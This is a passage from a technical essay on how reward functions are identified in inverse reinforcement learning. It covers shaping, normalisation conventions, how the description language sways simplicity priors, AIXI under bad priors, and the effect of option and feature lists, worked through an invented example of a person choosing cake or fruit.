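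Choosing a language in order to get sensible preferences is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is also a hard one to inspect, because it takes the form of thousands of code lengths. Several assumptions of the same kind can be written down separately:

- People's actions mostly serve their wants. This excludes the self-defeating account of Anna, but it also favours the account on which she makes no mistakes.
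- Regret is a sign of a mistake, which Armstrong has considered as a candidate. If Anna regrets the cake on most afternoons, this supports the diet account.
- Choices made calmly and in advance count for more than choices made on the spot. This supports the diet account too, unless she orders fruit because her colleagues can see the list.
- People resemble one another. If most people who behave like Anna turn out to be dieting, she probably is as well, but the learner needs some other way to find out what the rest of them want.

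Each assumption takes one line of English but far more in a programming language, because words like "regret" and "calmly" depend on theory of mind. A program that recognises regret has to distinguish it from politeness, because Anna may say she shouldn't have had the cake only out of custom. The assumptions can also conflict. If she never regrets the cake but always orders fruit in advance, the second assumption gives no sign that taking the cake was a mistake, while the third supports the diet account, and the designer has to decide which to follow.

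## What more observation of behaviour can and cannot settle

If the learner can use data to distinguish between the candidate preferences, the choice of description language eventually stops mattering. The limits of what data can distinguish are easiest to work out when the learner knows the planner and has to infer only the reward function. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed this problem in 1964, when he asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimises.

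### One free number for each situation

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what stays open when a noisily rational planner looks ahead. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight that the planner gives to the next period relative to this one, and set β to 1. The value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next situation)

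where V(s), the value of being in s, is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions. The planner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(next situation)

An observer who watches for long enough learns π and how one situation leads to another. But Cao and colleagues prove that any function V is consistent with the observed behaviour, so the behaviour gives no information about V. Suppose we pick any V and define r by the last formula. Then Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1, the sum of e^Q over the actions is e^V(s). The chosen V is therefore the value function for this reward, and the planner behaves exactly as observed.

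Counting unknowns leads to the same answer. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function has nk entries. The behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain undetermined, one for each situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that rewards for things that never happen under the observed policy are also undetermined.

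### Two rewards for the same lunches

Suppose Anna's colleagues eat cake together, and they include her in their conversation the next day if she takes cake but leave her out if she takes fruit. She takes cake on 80 per cent of days in both situations, and γ is 0.5. The table applies the formula to two choices of V.

| Situation | Choice | Probability | Reward if V is 0 in both situations | Reward if V is 4 when included, 0 when left out |
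|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Cake | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| Included | Fruit | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Left out | Cake | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.22 |
| Left out | Fruit | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

In the first reward function, Anna likes cake better than fruit by 1.39 and doesn't care about company. In the second, she likes fruit better by 0.61, but a day of company is worth 4 to her. Cake brings company tomorrow, which counts half as much as company today and so adds 2, giving cake a total lead of 2 − 0.61 = 1.39, the same as in the first.

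In the canteen, a program can use either reward function and reach the same decisions. At home, where what she eats has no effect on her colleagues, the first reward function predicts that she takes cake 80 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 35 per cent.

The two columns differ by what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999. It takes any function Φ of the situation and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

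γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history, these changes cancel except for the Φ of the starting situation, because the amount added on arrival at each situation is subtracted at the next step. All histories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. In Anna's case, Φ is −V.

Whether shaping matters at home depends on how the learner writes the reward. In the table, each reward belongs to a situation and a choice, so fruit keeps its lead of 0.61 wherever she eats. A learner that attaches rewards to outcomes could instead start from the first column, add 4 for beginning the day included and subtract 2 for being included the next day. In the canteen this gives the second column, because the penalty of 2 always falls on cake. At home the penalty is the same for cake and fruit, so the prediction goes back to 80 per cent cake. The two learners have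 the same data and match on every figure in the canteen, but they make different predictions about her groceries because they write rewards in different terms.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Shaping is one of several changes to a reward function that data can fail to detect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list which changes stay hidden for each kind of data, assuming an unlimited supply. Besides shaping, the main ones are:

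- Scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. If a machine dispenses cake or fruit at random with equal chances, a learner can't tell from Anna's use of it whether cake is worth 2 and fruit 0, or the reverse.
- Masking, which changes the rewards for events that can't happen or that nobody can reach.

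| Data | Changes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Shaping and redistribution |
| Choices of a perfectly rational person who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length | Masking of impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons between whole histories | Shaping with the same Φ in all starting situations, and masking of unreachable events |
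| Error-free comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Scaling and masking of impossible events, and in some environments any stretching that keeps zero and the order of rewards |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | Scaling, shaping with the same Φ in all starting situations, and masking of unreachable events |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If Anna picks cake over fruit in 88 of 100 comparisons, the learner can infer from her error rate that cake is better by about 2 units. If she never makes an error, the learner finds out only that cake is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring the size of a preference this way depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The inference also requires very flexible questions, such as whether a single moment is better than nothing.

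Strength of preference can be inferred from the noise in a person's choices only if β is known. A person with rewards ten times as large and a β one tenth as large would make each choice with the same probability.

### When the ambiguity matters

For a noisily rational person, the hidden changes are harmless as long as the program acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every reward function compatible with the person's behaviour then ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

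Perfectly rational choices reveal less about preferences than choices with occasional errors. If Anna always takes cake when the canteen offers cake, fruit and soup, a program can copy that choice but can't predict what she would take if the cake ran out. Error-free comparisons between pairs of dishes would show how she ranks them, but the ranking doesn't determine what she would choose when chance is involved. For example, she could rank cake above fruit and fruit above soup and either accept or refuse to swap the fruit for an even chance of cake or soup.

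A change in the environment's dynamics can make even redistribution harmful. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right or on either of the two squares diagonally to the right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these squares, while another might give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so the same steps are optimal under both. On a dry grid, where the agent always lands directly to the right, the step earns 1 under the first function but −1 under the second.

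They prove that the same thing can happen after any change in the dynamics, even a tiny change in a single situation. Whatever the true reward function is, behaviour in the old environment is also compatible with a reward function that disagrees badly with the true one in the new environment. They measure disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks worst-case regret, and some compatible reward functions are 1 apart, the maximum. Changing the discount factor γ has the same effect in any environment where actions make a difference.

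These theorems show that badly wrong rewards are among the candidates, but not that a learner will pick one. The risk also depends on what information the learner lets a reward use. Redistribution is impossible if rewards can't depend on an action's outcome. That restriction protects the program only if what the person wants doesn't depend on outcomes either, and Anna's wish for company may depend on them.

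### Watching people in many environments

An observer who also sees Anna eat at home can separate her two rewards. Her choices there depend only on how much she likes each food, so they show whether she prefers cake. If she favours cake more strongly in the canteen, the difference must come from the value of company.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two noisily rational agents have the same reward function but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. "Sufficiently different" means, roughly, that no change to V can go undetected in both environments at once. They warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

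The two agents can be the same person in two places or two people who want the same things. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the case of several experts. But with two people, we have to assume that they share a reward function, and their behaviour can't fully confirm that assumption.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises when different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, such as when one is double the other. They regard it as superficial. Experimental ambiguity arises when the learner has seen too few environments, and observing behaviour in more of them can remove it. If the learner can choose any environments, the number it needs to identify a reward over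 d situations to within an error of ε grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). Going from 100 situations to 10,000 at an error of 0.01 raises that number by about half. In a simple maze, their method did much better than methods that used behaviour from a single environment.

A designer can't put Anna in any environment at will, and the proofs that doing so would settle her reward r assume that her planner is known. Each new observation then gives an equation about r. If the planner is unknown too, every environment adds an equation but also new unknowns about how she plans there. Suppose she takes cake 80 per cent of the time in the canteen and 35 per cent at home. If her planner is noisily rational, this shows that she likes fruit and values company. But she may love cake in both places and find it easier to keep to a diet at home, or she may have no preferences and just have different habits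 in each place.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that every reward function fits every policy still applies when a learner watches Anna in more places, because the place can count as part of the situation. The extra observations show what she does in more situations, but not how much of her behaviour comes from what she wants and how much from mistakes.

More environments can still rule out a particular planner. In a single environment, a noisily rational planner can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, since the formula for r always has a solution. With two environments, there may be no reward function that fits both. Under this planner, moving from the canteen to home must change Anna's log odds of taking cake by the same amount on days when she is included as on days when she is left out, because the move removes only the value of tomorrow's company. If the amounts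 differ, no single reward function fits both places. Something in the learner's model must then be wrong, but the mismatch doesn't settle whether to change the planner or let her wants vary from place to place.

### Wrong assumptions about the planner

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes making the planner more accurate either by adding detail from psychology by hand or by learning the planner from data. Neither method will produce a perfect model of a person, so Skalse and Abate ask how inaccurate the planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

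| Planner that the learner assumes | What the learner needs to get right | Errors it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, based on the value of acting optimally afterwards | The best policy | Any planner that takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| The same | The ranking of all policies | Only a wrong β |
| Noisily rational, allowing for its own future noise | The ranking of all policies | Only a wrong level of noise |
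| Perfectly rational | The best policy or the ranking | None |

The first row is encouraging for people who usually do what is best for them. But if Anna is on a diet, her most frequent choice at the counter is the wrong one, and watching more lunches will only make the learner more confident that she wants cake.

Small errors in γ can also do great damage. Skalse and Abate consider someone who can go straight to a destination or stop at an intermediate point. Suppose a reward function adds 900 for reaching the intermediate point and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. If γ is 0.90, the two cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. If γ is 0.89, they leave a bonus of 10 for stopping. If all other rewards are worth 1 or 2 points, that bonus decides the route. A learner that avoids large or intricate rewards would seldom choose this reward function, so the harm in practice depends on the learner's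 inductive bias.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy, though the simplest examples are less worrying. Someone who takes cake 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who takes it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Both are nearly indifferent, so confusing them does little harm to either.

All of these are worst cases. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong planners led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate planners reduced those errors. Improving the planner may therefore help even where no theorem guarantees that it will.

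### Picking one reward by convention

Even unlimited data on behaviour are often consistent with several reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that no inductive bias can then guarantee the right answer. If two reward functions produce the same data, any fixed tie-breaking rule picks the same answer for both, and when a task requires telling them apart, that answer is wrong for at least one. A compromise helps only a little, because its distance from one of the two is still at least half the distance between them.

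A preference for simple rewards can nevertheless work most of the time. Skalse and Abate consider a case where the true reward function is probably simple and the learner looks for simple ones. If all the simple rewards that fit the data are close together, the learner will probably come close to the truth. This requires a description language in which what people actually want is short to describe and the misleading alternatives are long.

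Economists usually break the tie with an explicit convention called a normalisation. John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines sets the reward of a reference action to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats this as one case of a broader rule:

average of r(s, a), weighted by μ(a | s), = g(s)

The designer chooses the weights μ and the target g for each situation. With g set to zero, putting all the weight on one action gives Rust's convention, while equal weights make the rewards in each situation add up to zero. The paper proves that each rule of this form leaves exactly one compatible reward function. To find it, a learner estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier, then solves for V by regression.

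Different conventions can imply different tastes. Suppose γ is still 0.5 and Anna still takes cake on 80 per cent of the days when she is included, but on only 50 per cent of the days when she is left out. The table shows the rewards for a day when she is left out, and what they predict if she eats at home that day.

| Convention | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Predicted chance of cake at home |
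|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit is always worth 0 | −0.46 | 0 | 39 per cent |
| Cake is always worth 0 | 0 | −0.24 | 56 per cent |

Each convention makes an assumption about Anna as well as choosing where to put zero on a scale. Setting fruit to zero in both situations means assuming that she gets no pleasure from being included when she eats fruit, and setting cake to zero means assuming the same for when she eats cake. These assumptions lead to opposite predictions about which food she takes more often.

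A normalisation, like a description language, can favour one reward function over others. In a language where fruit is worth zero unless a program states otherwise, the program for the reward function that follows the first convention can omit those entries, but programs for the alternatives must include them. If the extra entries add more length than the alternatives save elsewhere, a simplicity prior in that language favours the same reward function as the convention. The prior still gives the alternatives some credence, whereas the normalisation gives them none. The normalisation is easier to inspect, because it fits on one line and someone can ask whether fruit is worth the same to Anna in company and alone.

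The 2025 paper also proves that the convention does not affect how policies compare if the dynamics and γ stay fixed. To compare policies in that case, a learner can set V to zero and use log π as the reward, which scores each choice by how often the person makes it. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, in which Anna wants exactly what she does. The convention matters when someone changes the environment or reads the rewards as a description of what Anna wants.

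Outside information can replace a convention. If a second set of records shows how well people fared on average in each situation, the designer can take g from those records. In a simulation with 20 actions, the method had a mean squared error of 0.210 when it fixed the reward scale from 5,000 such records, and 0.443 when it used a reference action assumed to be worth zero. That action really was worth zero in the simulation, so the improvement came from having more data, not from correcting a false convention.

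### Acting well under every compatible reward

A program may not need to pick one reward function at all. Most existing methods take an arbitrary compatible one and act as if it were true, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They propose choosing the option x whose worst result is least bad:

choose x to minimise the maximum of loss(r, x) over all compatible r

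The smallest achievable maximum is how much the program could still lose. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too large, the designer has to collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee.

In the first canteen example, one reward function made cake better than fruit by 1.39 and the other made fruit better by 0.61. Suppose these are the only two candidates and the grocery program buys cake on a share x of days. Its regret per day is 1.39 × (1 − x) under the first and 0.61 × x under the second. The two are equal when x is about 0.69, which gives a regret of 0.43 whichever function is true. Always buying cake risks a regret of 0.61, and always buying fruit risks 1.39. Mixing the two lowers the worst-case regret, but the program is then certain to lose 0.43 a day, when it could have lost nothing by guessing correctly.

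The answer also depends on which rewards the designer allows and how large they can be. Anna's lunches are compatible with any value of company, so cake's lead at home could be any number. If the designer allows leads from −10 to 10, the program buys cake on half the days and may lose 5 a day, and observing her lunches has made no difference to what it does. Lazzati and Metelli avoid unlimited losses by keeping every reward between 0 and 1. But this limit is also a convention, and it affects how much weight each candidate gets. If β is unknown and the designer makes the rewards in the second candidate ten times as large, the share of cake falls from 69 per cent to 18 per cent.

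This approach uses a list of the candidates and a common scale instead of a ranking. It works best when the data have already ruled out the extreme candidates, which is possible when the planner is known. If the planner is unknown, every reward function remains compatible with the data, and Everitt and colleagues' limit on worst-case regret applies no matter how long the program watches Anna.

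## How many bits it takes to change the inferred preferences

When two accounts of a person predict the same behaviour, a simplicity prior favours the shorter one. A new description language can change which is shorter, but only if it changes the difference between their lengths by more than the original gap.

### The limit on the change in odds

Suppose that moving from language A to language B never lengthens a description by more than c₁ bits, and moving back never lengthens one by more than c₂ bits. Then for every hypothesis h,

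−c₂ ≤ K_B(h) − K_A(h) ≤ c₁

The log odds of h₁ over h₂, in bits, are K_A(h₂) − K_A(h₁) in language A and K_B(h₂) − K_B(h₁) in language B. Subtracting the first from the second gives

change in log odds = [K_B(h₂) − K_A(h₂)] − [K_B(h₁) − K_A(h₁)]

Both brackets lie between −c₂ and c₁, so the log odds change by at most c₁ + c₂ bits in either direction, and the odds by a factor of at most 2^(c₁ + c₂).

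Here is an invented example with c₁ = 7 and c₂ = 3, for two planner-reward pairs that are both compatible with Anna's behaviour.

| Language | Length of the first pair | Length of the second pair | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 bits | 44 bits | 16 to 1 for the first |
| B | 47 bits | 41 bits | 64 to 1 for the second |

Switching from A to B lengthens the first pair's description by 7 bits and shortens the second's by 3, so the log odds shift by the full 10 bits and the odds change by a factor of 1,024. If these are the only two candidates, a learner using A gives the first pair a probability of 94 per cent, while one using B gives the second pair 98 per cent. The first pair would have needed a lead of at least 10 bits in A to guarantee that B did not reverse the ranking. Real interpreters are often hundreds of bits long, so the guarantee usually requires a far larger lead.

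Li and Teng derive a related bound for the weight of a single hypothesis. If neither translator is longer than c bits, changing the machine multiplies the weight by at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in the hypothesis's length. The other comes from the change in the total that the learner divides by to make all the weights add up to 1. The odds between two hypotheses have the same limit of 4^c, because the total cancels out but both hypotheses' lengths can change. With c = 7, the limit is 16,384. Counting the two translators' lengths separately tightens it to 1,024.

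The actual change is often much smaller than the limit because rival accounts of one person share most of their code. Suppose language A has a built-in discounting planner that takes 40 bits to define in language B. If only the diet account uses the planner, it is 40 bits longer in B than in A while the cake account stays the same length, so the odds between them change by a factor of about a trillion. But two versions of the diet account that differ only in how much Anna regrets the cake both grow by 40 bits, so the odds between them stay the same. A designer can therefore estimate how much the language matters by looking at the parts that the rival accounts don't share.

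### How much data outweighs the language

If the two pairs in the table predict the same behaviour, the learner using B will favour the second by 64 to 1 however long it watches. Now suppose they predict different behaviour, the first is correct, and each observation adds one bit of evidence for it on average. The learner using B then needs about 6 observations to reach even odds and about 10 to reach the odds at which the learner using A started.

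| Observations | Probability of the first pair, using A | Probability of the first pair, using B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 94% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

The two learners' log odds stay 10 bits apart because both receive the same evidence. The gap stops mattering once both are nearly certain of the same answer.

One bit per observation is more than Anna's advance orders would supply. When she orders ten days ahead, the cake account gives a probability of 0.88 that she chooses cake, and the diet account about 0.48. If the diet account is correct, each order provides on average

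0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.88) + 0.52 × log₂(0.52/0.12) ≈ 0.68 bits

of evidence for it. Outweighing 10 bits would take about 15 orders, and outweighing 829 bits, the length of the Brainfuck interpreter, would take about 1,200. If the cake account is correct, each order provides only about 0.52 bits, so the same tasks take about 20 and 1,600 orders.

Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that the field's theorems hold whichever machine one uses. By that standard, the claim that one compatible pair is more probable than another is not a result of the theory, since some machines reverse it.

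### What comparable complexity leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if their lengths differ by at most c bits. Their Proposition 8 shows that the intended pair and its negation meet this condition in any c-reasonable language, and they conclude that complexity does not distinguish the two. But a difference of c bits means odds of 2^c to 1, so pairs of comparable complexity can have very different probabilities. The table shows what Proposition 8 permits when the intended pair and its negation are the only candidates.

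| c | Odds of the intended pair over its negation | Probability of the intended pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1 | 33% to 67% |
| 3 | Between 1 to 8 and 8 to 1 | 11% to 89% |
| 7 | Between 1 to 128 and 128 to 1 | 0.8% to 99.2% |
| 10 | Between 1 to 1,024 and 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% to 99.9% |

This weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion unless c is very small. It helps Kokotajlo, who argues that the negated pair is the intended pair plus two minus signs. If those signs added 10 bits, a learner comparing the two pairs could be 99.9 per cent sure that the intended one was right.

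In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the intended pair's lead over its negation is between −c and c bits in every c-reasonable language. Switching between two such languages therefore changes the lead by at most 2c bits, even if the interpreters are thousands of bits long.

Under Proposition 8, the negated pair can also be the shorter one, and an ordinary convention could make it so. Economists usually describe people as maximising utility, while control engineers describe controllers as minimising cost. In a language with a built-in minimising routine and terms for costs, the shortest description of Anna may be that she minimises a function that is high for cake and low for fruit. The grocery program will buy cake if it treats that function as a reward.

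Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, regard the convention that positive numbers are rewards and negative numbers are punishments as a bias that a machine can remove. They study environments that send an agent rewards, and they modify an ordinary machine so that every program must begin with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. POS leaves the rest of the program to run as before, while NEG makes the machine reverse the sign of every reward that goes into the program or comes out of it. Each program then has a counterpart of equal length for the environment with opposite rewards, so the two environments have exactly the same complexity.

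The construction also seems to work for planner-reward pairs, which Alexander and Hutter don't discuss. If NEG made the machine output the negation of a pair, the shortest programs for the intended pair and its negation would be equally long, even if their lengths differed by 10 bits on the original machine. Alexander and Hutter want this symmetry for a measure of intelligence, where an agent that ignores its rewards should score zero. For inferring preferences, the symmetry is a problem because the learner gives both pairs equal weight.

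A very small lead can be enough to decide what a program does. Suppose it gives the intended reward function R a probability of P and the negated one the rest, then maximises its expected reward:

P × R + (1 − P) × (−R) = (2P − 1) × R

If P is above one half, the program acts exactly as if it were certain of R. If P is below one half, it does the opposite, so a one-bit shift that takes P across one half reverses everything the program does. A designer could make the program more cautious, for example by letting it act only when it is 99 per cent sure, which requires a lead of about 6.6 bits.

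The degenerate pairs can also change the decision. The next table gives invented lengths in two languages, C and D, and weights relative to that of a 100-bit pair.

| Pair | Length in C | Weight in C | Length in D | Weight in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Negated | 102 | 1/4 | 102 | 1/4 |
| Greedy | 101 | 1/2 | 99 | 2 |
| Anti-greedy | 103 | 1/8 | 101 | 1/2 |
| Indifferent | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

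The indifferent pair's reward is zero everywhere, so it doesn't affect the decision. The negated pair cancels part of the intended pair's weight, and the anti-greedy pair cancels part of the greedy pair's. In C this leaves 3/4 of a unit of weight for the intended reward and 3/8 for the greedy one. If the intended reward puts fruit one point above cake at the counter, and the greedy reward puts cake one point above fruit, the program offers Anna fruit. In D the greedy reward has a weight of 3/2, so the program offers her cake. Shortening two of the five descriptions by 2 bits each changes the decision, even though the intended pair has the same length in both languages and stays 2 bits shorter than its negation.

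### When the learner's own actions decide what it sees

If the learner acts as well as observes, a change of machine can do permanent damage, as Leike and Hutter prove for the agent AIXI with two priors.

The indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares only about its next m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary machine. The new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a string s, and runs the remaining program p on U after combining each action with the matching bit of s:

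U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s)

Xor leaves an action unchanged if the bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. Because the prior gives equal weight to every string s, each action that reaches the environment is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the agent chose. All policies therefore have the same expected reward over the m steps. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine does not change.

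Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects that deviating from a policy π will probably end its reward forever. If ξ is the agent's ordinary mixture of environments, and ν is the same mixture with that punishment added, the prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent deviates, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so on average

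(1 × 0 + ε × 1) / (1 + ε) < ε

The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.001, odds of 1,000 to 1, or about 10 bits, are enough to make it follow π for its whole lifetime.

Leike and Hutter give upper limits on the length of the translators between the ordinary machine U and each bad machine. K(U) is the length of the shortest program that runs U on itself.

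| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

In the last column, the indifference prior takes one bit for each step it makes pointless, while the number of bits for the dogmatic prior doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds a third prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that relies on proofs, from taking any action. Running U's programs on that prior's machine takes no extra bits.

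A predictor recovers from a bad choice of machine because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted. A hypothesis that keeps giving low probabilities to the digits that appear loses weight, so the invariance theorem can limit the extra errors to a constant. An agent may never recover, because its actions determine which observations it receives. AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows, but the dogmatic prior predicts punishment only for actions AIXI never takes, so no observation refutes those predictions. Leike and Hutter note that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and they conclude from their examples that none can exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of a prior under which AIXI never learns to act optimally.

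Leike and Hutter compare acting with predicting by giving AIXI a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third digit right, a dogmatic prior built around π makes AIXI do the same, which is worse than tossing a coin. But an agent that cares only about the next reward predicts well even with this prior, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it.

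One remedy is to make the agent explore. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proves that this method's expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, whatever prior it starts with. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in 1,000 comes from the ordinary mixture, so the agent would eventually deviate and find out whether the punishment was real. If it is real, the agent is trapped for good, and Leike's guarantee still holds because every action is then equally bad.

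Leike and Hutter's results suggest a similar risk for the program that orders Anna's groceries, although their paper doesn't discuss learners that infer human preferences. Suppose the first pair in the example of languages A and B implies that she would be happier without cake, and the second that she would be badly upset. The program can find out which is right by ordering no cake for a week. If the first pair is right, the program gains 1 unit a week for the next 50 weeks. If the second is right, it loses 100 units at once.

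In language A, the odds are 16 to 1 for the first pair, and the trial has an expected gain of about 41 units, so the program runs it and learns which pair is correct. In language B, the odds are 64 to 1 for the second pair, and the trial has an expected loss of about 98 units. The program therefore never runs the trial, so it doesn't make the few informative observations that would correct its error.

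This risk is smaller when mistakes do less harm and the program plans further ahead. If upsetting Anna meant a loss of only 10 units and the program planned for 1,000 weeks, the trial would be worthwhile even in B, with an expected gain of about 15 units against an expected loss of about 10. This agrees with an exception Leike and Hutter mention. An agent's policy does approach the best one if the agent considers only environments in which it can always return to any earlier situation, and if it plans further and further ahead.

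Exploration helps the grocery program less than it helps AIXI, because AIXI receives its reward as a number, whereas the program sees only how Anna reacts to the missing cake. If two accounts of her preferences predict the same cheerful reaction, because one of them attributes it to good manners, the trial doesn't change the odds between them that were set by the description language.

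## Reward learners built by hand: features, options and goal grammars

Researchers could directly test whether the description language matters in working systems by giving two learners the same observations, changing only the language, and comparing the preferences they infer. Few have set out to do this, but several have come close while working on other problems. The change is easiest to see in systems whose language a designer wrote by hand, as a list of options or features, a grammar of goals, a set of written principles or a class of planners.

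### Listing the options

Under noisy rationality, the probability of an option depends on which other options are on the list as well as on their values. Suppose someone walks to work by a left route half the time and by a right route the other half. A learner that lists each route once infers that they are equally good. If the designer lists the left route twice, the model becomes

P(left) = 2e^L / (2e^L + e^R)

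where L and R are the values of the two routes. For this to equal one half, e^R has to be twice e^L, so R − L = ln 2, or about 0.69. The learner now infers that the person prefers the right route, although the person's behaviour is the same.

The same fault can make the learner miss Anna's preference for cake. She takes cake at seven lunches in eight. If the only options are cake and fruit, the learner infers that she prefers cake by ln 7, or about 1.95. But if it lists seven identical slices of cake separately and the fruit once, it expects an indifferent person to take cake seven times in eight, so it infers that Anna is indifferent. With ten slices on the list, it infers that she prefers fruit by 0.36.

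The list changes how well each reward function fits the data, so strictly speaking it isn't part of a simplicity prior. This makes the error harder to correct than a bad prior, because observing more lunches only makes the learner more certain of the wrong values.

Economists and psychologists already knew about the problem of duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that it is hard to avoid in robotics, because the possible movements of an arm form a continuum in which some movements have many near-copies and others have few. They correct the formula by dividing each movement's weight by its total similarity to all the movements on the list:

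P(x) ∝ e^R(x) / (sum of the similarity of x to every listed movement)

Similarity is highest between movements with the same features and falls as their features diverge. Two exact copies of a route each get half the weight, so together they count as one route.

Bobu and colleagues tested both formulas on people choosing a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left. A separate group of 37 people saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41 per cent chose the left. Given the first group's preferences, noisy rationality predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would choose the left, while the corrected formula predicts 47.5 per cent. The result is clear evidence against noisy rationality, but the sample is too small to show that the corrected formula is exactly right. The two groups faced different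 options, so this experiment didn't hold the data fixed.

In Bobu and colleagues' robot experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. No program can list every path the arm might take, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues analysed the same demonstration with ten different samples at each of five sizes, from 10 paths to 1,000, and measured how much the inferred preferences varied. In the laptop task, the corrected formula gave significantly more consistent results than noisy rationality with samples of up to 100 paths, but there was no significant difference with 300 or more. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the corrected formula was less consistent than noisy rationality. They suggest that noisy rationality gives most weight to demonstrations with few near-copies,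 so the same few demonstrations dominate the inference whichever sample the learner uses.

This shows that the list of options affects what a learner infers from the same demonstration, particularly when the list is short. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the result doesn't show which formula is more accurate. The correction also depends on the features that define similarity. Anna's seven slices count as one option only if the features don't distinguish them, so recording each slice's position on the tray may separate them again.

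### Choosing the features

When a learner lacks a feature that matters to someone, it may assign that feature's weight to a correlated feature. Suppose Anna's reward for a dish is 3 × health − 1 × price, and every extra euro in her canteen buys exactly one more point of health. A learner without a health feature can fit her choices perfectly with a reward of 2 × price. It infers that she likes spending money, so it would choose the most expensive cake for her in a supermarket, where a higher price doesn't necessarily mean healthier food.

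Adding health to the list doesn't solve the problem as long as health and price rise together. With price in euros, any two weights that add up to 2 fit her choices equally well, so the learner's inductive bias decides between them. A common bias favours small weights by penalising the sum of their squares, which here gives each feature a weight of 1. With price in cents, a weight of 0.02 on price explains her choices almost completely, and the weight on health falls to 0.0002. The learner then infers that she hardly cares about health, even though her choices are the same.

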